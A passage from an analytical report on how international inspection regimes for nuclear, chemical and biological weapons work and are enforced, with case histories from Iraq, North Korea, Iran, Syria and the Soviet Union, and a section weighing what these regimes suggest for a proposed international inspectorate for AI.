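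The NPT does not require states to accept the protocol, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force by mid-2025. Lyman reports that the Agency's head of safeguards conceded that even with the protocol's extra powers, inspectors could not be sure of finding every undeclared activity. They still need a reason to look in a particular place, and for that they depend on information from outside the declared plants.

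### Judging the state as a whole

Since the 1990s the Agency has moved from checking each plant separately to checking whether everything it knows about a country is consistent. Krawec sorts the evidence into three kinds: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. One internal database searches news, scientific journals and social media twice a day for nuclear keywords. Software ranks the results, but an analyst responsible for the country has to confirm each item before it counts as evidence.

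Agency specialists use this evidence to work out how the country could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. One path might be to divert declared spent fuel, extract the plutonium secretly in a declared plant, and turn it into metal somewhere undeclared. They estimate how long each path would take with the country's existing industry and skills. The Agency classes paths of up to two years as near term and those of five years or more as long term. Inspectors check short paths and those involving the most sensitive material more often and more intensively. Because a path fails if any step fails, inspectors can concentrate on the steps that are easiest to detect.

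In the early 2010s Russia and several other governments objected that tailoring inspections to each country would let politics influence them. The Agency responded by excluding any judgement about a government's intentions from the analysis and standardising the technical estimates. This answers much of the objection, although the Agency must still judge which outside information to trust. It also means that a country with an advanced and honest nuclear industry can expect more scrutiny than a hostile country with little technical skill. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied its revised procedure to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

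The Agency then draws a conclusion about each state for the year. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the Agency can conclude at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, and the specialists find no sign of undeclared material or activities, the Agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covers only the material it selected for safeguards in the facilities they offered.

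A state receives the broader conclusion only after years of evaluation. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states received it for 2025, and that the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force. Ukraine did not receive it because the war kept inspectors from some declared material, although they found nothing suspicious. In Iran, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material at several facilities. In 2024, it had also declined to draw a conclusion for the 15 states that then had the old small quantities protocol. Other governments can therefore infer from a missing conclusion that inspectors could not see enough, but not whether the state has something to hide.

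### Sorting chemicals by danger

Chemical weapons have no equivalent of the significant quantity, because no single material is essential to all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, so a plant may hold chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. Intent is hard for inspectors to verify, so the convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, ranked by the danger they pose and how much legitimate industry uses them.

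| Group | Examples | Yearly amount above which a site must declare | Notice of a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | 100 g for most research | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and sulphur mustard | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
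| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours |

Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian use, and a state party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or work on protection. The last row covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals but might have equipment that could make them.

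The schedules stayed unchanged for more than two decades. In March 2018 the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The general ban already made Novichoks illegal as weapons, but they were not on the schedules, so no state had to declare making small amounts for research.

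The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its lists of chemicals than for other amendments. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General, the Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the change passes unless a state party objects within 90 days. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok-type agents in October 2018, and the Council backed them in January 2019. The Council rejected a rival Russian list, and Russia then objected to the three countries' proposal, which sent the matter to the full Conference. In November 2019 the Conference adopted that proposal and a shortened version of Russia's, both by consensus. The additions, which also cover a group of nerve agents called carbamates, took effect in June 2020.

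The procedure worked, even between governments that blamed each other for the poisoning, but about twenty months passed before the proposal took effect. States also had a reason not to act sooner, because would-be poisoners could learn from a public entry in the schedules which structures to try.

### Declarations and routine inspections

Each state party has a national authority that collects figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW every year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the figures cover how much a site made, processed or consumed, and what it expects to do in the coming year. Import and export figures provide a partial check, because one country's declared exports should match its partners' declared imports. But the two often differ for innocent reasons, such as different customs rules or shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next.

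At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors have up to 96 hours. They compare production records with the declaration, walk the process lines and check that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Visits to Schedule 3 sites and to plants in the unlisted group normally last no more than 24 hours, and inspectors look mainly for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. They look out for features the declared product does not explain, such as unusually corrosion-resistant reactors or heavy-duty ventilation. They can also ask for samples.

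Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year across roughly 5,000 sites liable to inspection, an average of about one visit per site every twenty years. The secretariat visits the more dangerous sites much more often and chooses among the rest partly at random, so no operator can count on going a decade without an inspection. This is still far less scrutiny than the IAEA's continuous monitoring of a plutonium store.

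Inspectors verified declared weapons much more closely. They checked stockpiles against declarations, sealed stores and monitored destruction plants until the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. By then, possessor states had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent under OPCW supervision. Verification is easiest when a state admits to having weapons and wants to prove it has destroyed them.

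### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention provides for challenge inspections to find hidden weapons. Any state party may request one at any place, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The secretariat cannot launch one itself, however strong its suspicions. Wasil and colleagues write that the OPCW can send inspectors to any member state to look for banned production, which is true only with this qualification.

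The requesting state names the place and explains its concern. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside within 108. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect the site.

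As of 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state party had requested a challenge inspection. The secretariat and several governments have rehearsed the procedure, so lack of preparation is not the main reason.

Politics explains more of states' reluctance to request an inspection. A request is in effect a public accusation, and the accused state can respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own military sites. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site. Worst of all, inspectors might find nothing, either because the intelligence was wrong or because the state used the four and a half days before full access to remove the evidence. The accused would then have an official report in its favour. If the Council decided that the request was an abuse, it could consider making the accuser pay towards the inspection.

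Governments have also had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. They can ask one another for clarification under the convention, and a state that has been attacked can invite experts to examine the attack, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. In Syria, the OPCW used special fact-finding missions. Supporters of challenge inspections argue that they deter cheating even when nobody requests one, because no government can be sure of keeping inspectors out of a secret factory. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed from the record, and the threat becomes less believable with each year that passes without a request.

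The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which the Agency can request itself without an accusation by another government. Special inspections have not become routine either. The Agency made its best-known request in 1993 to North Korea, which refused.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Companies fear that inspectors will learn their manufacturing secrets, and armed forces fear that an inspection is a cover for spying. Few governments would have agreed to open undeclared sites without some protection against these risks. Both the nuclear and chemical systems therefore use managed access, which lets the host hide what is irrelevant to the inspection as long as it helps inspectors answer the question they were sent to investigate.

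During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and switch off computers. It may limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random, or admit only one inspector to a particular area. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the team's concern by other means. If it refuses to let anyone open a shrouded tank, for example, it might offer a sample from the pipe below. The Additional Protocol gives states similar rights in nuclear plants, and the Agency must also agree to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises.

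These bargains can be very specific, as they are at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. Owners keep the centrifuge design secret, with good reason, since it would help a country make weapon material. Inspectors therefore spend most of their time outside the centrifuge halls. They may enter at short notice a limited number of times a year to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to produce highly enriched uranium.

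Rules also govern what inspectors do with the information they collect. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and the organisation classifies what it receives by sensitivity. A special commission can hear disputes between states over alleged leaks.

The OPCW protects companies' confidential information partly through the design of its instruments. When inspectors analyse a sample at a factory, they can run the software in a blinded mode, which compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and reports only the matches. This keeps the company's other ingredients secret, but it also means the instrument will not report a new poison that nobody has added to the library.

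## What happens when a state breaks the rules

An inspector who finds undeclared uranium or traces of a nerve agent can only report it. Governments then decide what to do in a series of votes, and a case can stop at any of them. A state can also obstruct a case earlier by keeping inspectors out. Since 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors has reported six states to the UN Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements. The outcomes range from complete disarmament to one state carrying out six nuclear tests.

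### From a finding to the Security Council

Iran's latest case shows how slow enforcement can be. Inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). Reporting Iran to the Security Council required another resolution, which the Board passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against it.

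France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the resolution, and thirteen other states co-sponsored it. The four governments argued in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), that the IAEA's Statute obliged the Board to report its finding and that the Board had put this off at meeting after meeting to give Iran time. But the Statute sets no deadline, and the Board had also waited in an earlier Iranian case, from September 2005 to February 2006.

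Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may refer a state to the Security Council without proof of a bomb programme if the Agency cannot verify that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The IAEA's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), records that the Agency could not verify this in Iran. A state that shuts inspectors out may therefore still be referred, even if it successfully hides its activities.

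The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, a power that neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and it fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. The Council usually sets up a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate evasion, but a veto can block their work too.

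| State | How the breach came to light | Board's report | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections after the Gulf War | 1991 | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm |
| Romania | Disclosure by a new government | 1992 | None needed |
| North Korea | Agency samples that contradicted its declaration | 1993, again in 2003 | Appeal to comply in 1993, sanctions in 2006 |
| Libya | Its own admission, after the seizure of centrifuge parts at sea | 2004 | Welcomed its disarmament |
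| Iran | Disclosure by an exile group, then inspections | 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | Israeli air strike on a suspected reactor | 2011 | None |
| Iran | Uranium traces at undeclared sites | 2026 | A meeting in October 2026 |

### Iraq and North Korea

In 1991, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi enrichment programme that had been running for most of a decade. An official history of the Agency, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, calls the failure to detect it the most serious threat to the credibility of safeguards since they began. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel under safeguards, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed. Coalition bombing ended the attempt in January 1991.

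Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Agency could visit only agreed places and missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraq disarmed because it lost that war. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let inspectors go wherever they wished. By the late 1990s the Agency had dismantled everything it could find of the nuclear programme. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002, again free to go anywhere, when the United States was alleging that Iraq had restarted the programme. On 7 March 2003 the Agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and American search teams later found that ElBaradei had been right.

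North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992, years after the deadline. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. The Agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium. In early 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council only asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing, and China, which opposed sanctions, abstained.

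The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and Agency inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and declared in January 2003 that it had left the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again a month later. The Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test and more than thirteen years after the Board's first report.

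Governments knew what inspectors had found in North Korea for a decade before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a temporary freeze held back its plutonium production. Marginal Revolution's shorter account, in which North Korea wanted the bomb and simply left, omits both facts. The sanctions are now harder to monitor because in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated evasion.

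### Iran's first referral and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors went there and uncovered years of undeclared work. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them three times by 2010. Russia and China voted for all four rounds. Every stage of the process worked in this case, although more than four years passed between the disclosure and the first sanctions.

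*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits sanctions on Iran with bringing about the negotiations that produced the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, arguing that it gave Iran too much for too little, though inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

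The negotiators foresaw that a veto might protect Iran if it cheated, so they created the "snapback" procedure. A party to the agreement could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which meant that a veto could only help to restore them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025. China and Russia proposed six more months for talks, but nine of the Council's fifteen members voted against and two abstained, as Middle East Eye reported. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025.

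Russia and China deny that the snapback ever took effect. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American draft on monitoring the sanctions, despite 11 votes in favour. Although the snapback kept a veto from blocking the decision, it could not make Russia and China carry it out.

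### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined the campaign, which lasted twelve days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since.

Inspectors also cannot say where Iran's most sensitive material is. Murphy reports the Agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks. That stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the Agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026 they had not verified it for seventeen months, although the Agency believed more than 200 kg remained at one site.

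Several attempts to restore inspections failed. When the Board passed a resolution in November 2025 urging full cooperation, Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspectors would return (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war, and their first attacks killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum on ending the war, signed in June, led the Agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, to expect inspections to resume (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again in the week of the September referral. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the new war has also hit nuclear facilities, while The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* describes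 no major strikes on them since June 2025.

The Board debated access again on 19 November 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and noted that the Agency had lost track of the enriched uranium a year and a half earlier. In the previous quarter, the Agency had inspected only one Iranian site, the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

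Iran replied that the attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal inspections impossible. It also objected that the United States, which sits on the Board, would learn what inspectors found and might use the information to choose targets. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

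Events at Isfahan give both sides some support. Iran declared a new enrichment plant there on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and stopped the inspection. Seventeen months later, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Air strikes may make it dangerous to let inspectors in, but they hardly explain why Iran could not tell the Agency what survived. Iran's argument also does not answer the original finding of non-compliance, which concerned traces that inspectors had asked about long before the first strike.

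Iran's fear about targeting is harder to dismiss. A government at war has reason not to tell a Board that includes its enemy where its remaining uranium is, even if the Agency itself leaks nothing. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the Agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, instead set a political condition, saying at the end of November that the Agency could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks (Rahman, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, 2026). Iranian members of parliament were by then debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events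 have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Syria and Russia under the chemical weapons ban

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of weapons chemicals, and the last of these left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. But chlorine attacks continued, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun.

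A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. Governments got around the veto by acting through the OPCW, where no state has one. In June 2018 its Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria was the first member to receive this penalty.

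The suspension had little practical effect on Syria's government, and Russia's veto protected it from stronger measures. OPCW inspectors had said for years, correctly, that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them controlled access. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to search for the hidden weapons. In 2026 the organisation was still working to destroy banned munitions there.

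Russia is a harder case because it can veto any Security Council measure against itself. In September 2017 it finished destroying its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes under OPCW supervision. The Salisbury poisoning followed less than six months later. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but the organisation did not name a culprit. Russia denied responsibility, but Britain and its allies blamed it, expelled Russian diplomats and imposed their own sanctions.

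In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, including the choking agent chloropicrin. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts confirmed that samples from the front contained a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, but it remains a member of the organisation, which cannot expel it. Wasil writes incorrectly that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW" and that the organisation can remove a member.

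### Disarmament that inspectors confirmed

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in March 1993. The Agency then had to establish how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made, which is harder than measuring its current stock. South Africa gave inspectors years of operating records from its enrichment plant and let them interview staff and visit any site they asked to see. The inspectors also watched workers fill in the shafts that South Africa had drilled for a nuclear test. Later that year the Agency reported no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived.

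At nearly the same time, the Agency was trying to use similar methods to reconstruct North Korea's past plutonium production. It established that the country's declaration was wrong but could not determine how much plutonium was missing, because North Korea refused the necessary access. The difference in outcome was due much more to the two governments than to the inspectors' skill.

Eight states declared stockpiles under the chemical weapons ban, and by July 2023 they had destroyed everything they declared. Russia finished five years after the convention's final deadline of 2012, and the United States finished eleven years after it. Other members tolerated the delay but required regular progress reports, since both countries were still destroying their weapons and nobody could have forced them to go faster safely. But this record covers only declared weapons, and Syria's case shows that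 a government can destroy a large stockpile under supervision while keeping another.

### Whether the treaty itself restrains states

Cases of breach provide little evidence about the states that might have built weapons and did not. A simple count makes the NPT look extremely effective. The Board has reported six of the roughly 185 non-nuclear states that have joined the treaty, or about 3%. Four UN members never joined. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons, and the fourth, South Sudan, became independent only in 2011.

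States choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so comparing members with non-members is a poor measure of its effect. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, while most members had no plans to build them. Members would therefore be much less likely to have nuclear weapons even if the treaty had never changed a government's mind. The comparison can also understate the treaty's effect, since a state that wants nuclear weapons may join to get civilian technology or avoid suspicion.

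*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) compared states year by year from 1939 to 1992. It modelled the effect of NPT membership separately for starting a weapons programme and for possessing weapons, controlling for military threats, technical capacity and domestic politics. NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system as a whole. The controls reduce selection bias but do not remove it, because they cannot capture how much a particular government wanted a bomb, which could also affect whether it joined the treaty. The data also end before the Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access.

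Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) addressed selection more directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. They used the treaties each state had joined to estimate its underlying willingness to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Joining the NPT was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. This is better evidence that the treaty matters, though a government's general attitude to treaties is an imperfect guide to its secret military plans. Neither study separates the effect of inspections from that of the promise itself, or from the pressure allies put on states to join.

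### Whether the inspectors or the governments failed

The four governments that proposed the September 2026 resolution said the IAEA's inspectors "have done their job". Defenders of the IAEA and the OPCW often say the same of both bodies' whole records, arguing that the experts detected the breaches and governments failed to act.

Inspectors have seldom uncovered violations on their own. Of the seven cases in the table, only North Korea's began mainly with the Agency's own measurements. Even in Iran, inspectors found the uranium traces partly by following up foreign intelligence, and Israel had publicly identified one of the sites before they took samples there. Intelligence services, exiles and new governments revealed most of the other cases. Inspectors have been much better at establishing the facts once they knew where to look. They were right about North Korea's plutonium, the absence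 of a revived Iraqi programme in 2003 and the gaps in Syria's chemical declaration.

Governments have acted against some violations and not others. They did very little when the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Syria's reactor in 2011, and Russia's vetoes protected the Syrian government after chemical attacks. But the United States negotiated a freeze in North Korea that lasted eight years, and the great powers used sanctions and then a deal to restrain Iran. Some of the worst damage to inspection came from governments' own actions. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were successfully verifying it, and the 2025 strikes on Iran, whatever they did to its enrichment plants, left the IAEA unable to account for the country's uranium.

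The view that the bodies failed is most plausible for Iraq before 1991, but even there, governments had limited where inspectors could go. The most defensible conclusion is that inspectors can usually give governments reliable facts about a known suspect if they get access. They cannot guarantee that they will find a well-hidden programme, and they have little influence over what governments do with the facts.

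### What Iran suggests about an "IAEA for AI"

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI but draws a cautious lesson from Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. The IAEA arguably had comparable access and reputation in Iran, and nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions, yet bombs were falling as Brundage wrote. An inspectorate could help governments enforce rules they all want, such as keeping AI from making biological weapons easy to build, but it could not settle what to do about a state that thinks breaking the rules will make it safer.

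Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran enriched much more easily than they could learn whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel disagreed about whether they had. In AI, the counterpart might be a company that quietly turns off a safety feature because it slows research. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help, but leaves open which risks they could monitor.

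Timing may be the more serious difficulty. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give governments time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent interval for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or less, though it might be months for others. The nuclear system has never responded nearly that fast. Iran's first case took more than four years from disclosure to sanctions, and its second took fifteen months from the Board's finding to the Security Council. If the short estimates are right, governments would have to authorise responses to violations of an AI agreement in advance, because a referral would arrive far too late.

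Wasil is less worried about agreements breaking down, because an AI agreement need not last forever. It might only have to hold back dangerous development elsewhere until an international laboratory learned to build advanced systems safely, which Wasil suggests could take 10, 30 or 50 years. The nuclear deals with hostile states held for less time. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and Iran stayed within the main limits of the 2015 agreement for about three and a half. Wasil's argument therefore works only if the research is faster than Wasil suggests or the agreement lasts longer than those two did.

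Marginal Revolution argues that an AI inspectorate would need strong American backing and American supremacy in AI. American pressure helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the American withdrawal later undid it. An inspectorate that depends so heavily on one country can lose that country's support after an election, and states under inspection know this when they decide how much to reveal.

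## Biological weapons: why states created no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has almost as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no international body checks whether its members comply. In the 1990s governments tried to create an inspectorate for the BWC modelled on the OPCW, but the attempt collapsed after more than six years of talks. This attempt is the fullest test so far of whether an inspection system designed for one technology can be applied to another.

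### What the convention bans

Article I bars a state party from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons designed to spread them. As with chemicals, the ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. But the convention has no schedules of agents or thresholds, and each government first judges for itself how much anthrax its vaccine research needs.

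The lack of inspectors goes back to the treaty's origins. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical ones for later. The United States backed this plan after ending its own $300-million-a-year programme in 1969, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. American planners doubted that biological weapons were much use to a country that had nuclear ones. Britain's draft would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and the text it agreed with the United States in 1971 left out these investigations. The convention took effect in 1975.

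### What a suspicious government can do

A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it directly or ask for a meeting of all the parties. Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects on the island. The parties could not agree on whether the allegation was true.

The stronger step is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint. In late 2022 it alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and asked the Council for a commission of inquiry. China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The Secretary-General can now send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not secret production, under a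 procedure separate from the convention.

States parties have also agreed to send one another yearly reports on matters such as biodefence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody verifies these reports. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives 113 as the highest number of reports submitted in one year. The convention had 189 parties by September 2025, so even in the best year about two in five sent nothing.

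The unit that collects them is the nearest thing the convention has to a secretariat. States parties created it in 2006 and pay for it, and it sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It organises their meetings, encourages other states to join and keeps a database of offers and requests for assistance. It has four staff posts, one of them approved only until 2027, and no right to visit a laboratory. A guide to the treaty, *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, puts the annual budget for the whole convention at just over $2.1 million in 2024. That is roughly a fortieth of what the OPCW spends.

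### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of three governments responsible for keeping the convention's official records, was expanding its biological weapons programme as the convention came into force. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, to work alongside its military laboratories. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

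In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and did so again when the United States raised the outbreak under the convention in 1980. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The argument lasted until 1994, when the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the likely day of the leak.

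Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. Their hosts had cleaned equipment and evaded questions, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia then agreed to further visits, which stopped in the mid-1990s before any foreign team had entered its military laboratories. The United States still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

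In the later argument over inspections, supporters could point out that a treaty without inspectors had failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme ever built, while opponents could point out that even experts who knew exactly where to look had struggled to get proof their hosts would accept.

### The attempt to copy the chemical model

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. Over the next two years the group examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images and surveys of scientific publications to interviews and sampling inside plants. It concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some could strengthen the convention, especially in combination. For instance, inspectors can learn little from a state's declaration about a site until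 they can compare it with the site itself.

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to declare its relevant activities to a "future Organization" within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. Nearly all of this provision was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. In spring 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages.

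Tóth's text would have created an organisation with the same main organs as the OPCW. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, and inspectors would have paid short visits to some declared sites, chosen at random. The host would have decided how much to show them. A state could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious facility, but it would have gone ahead only if a majority of the executive council voted for it. This procedure was weaker than the chemical convention's challenge inspection, which needs no vote to go ahead.

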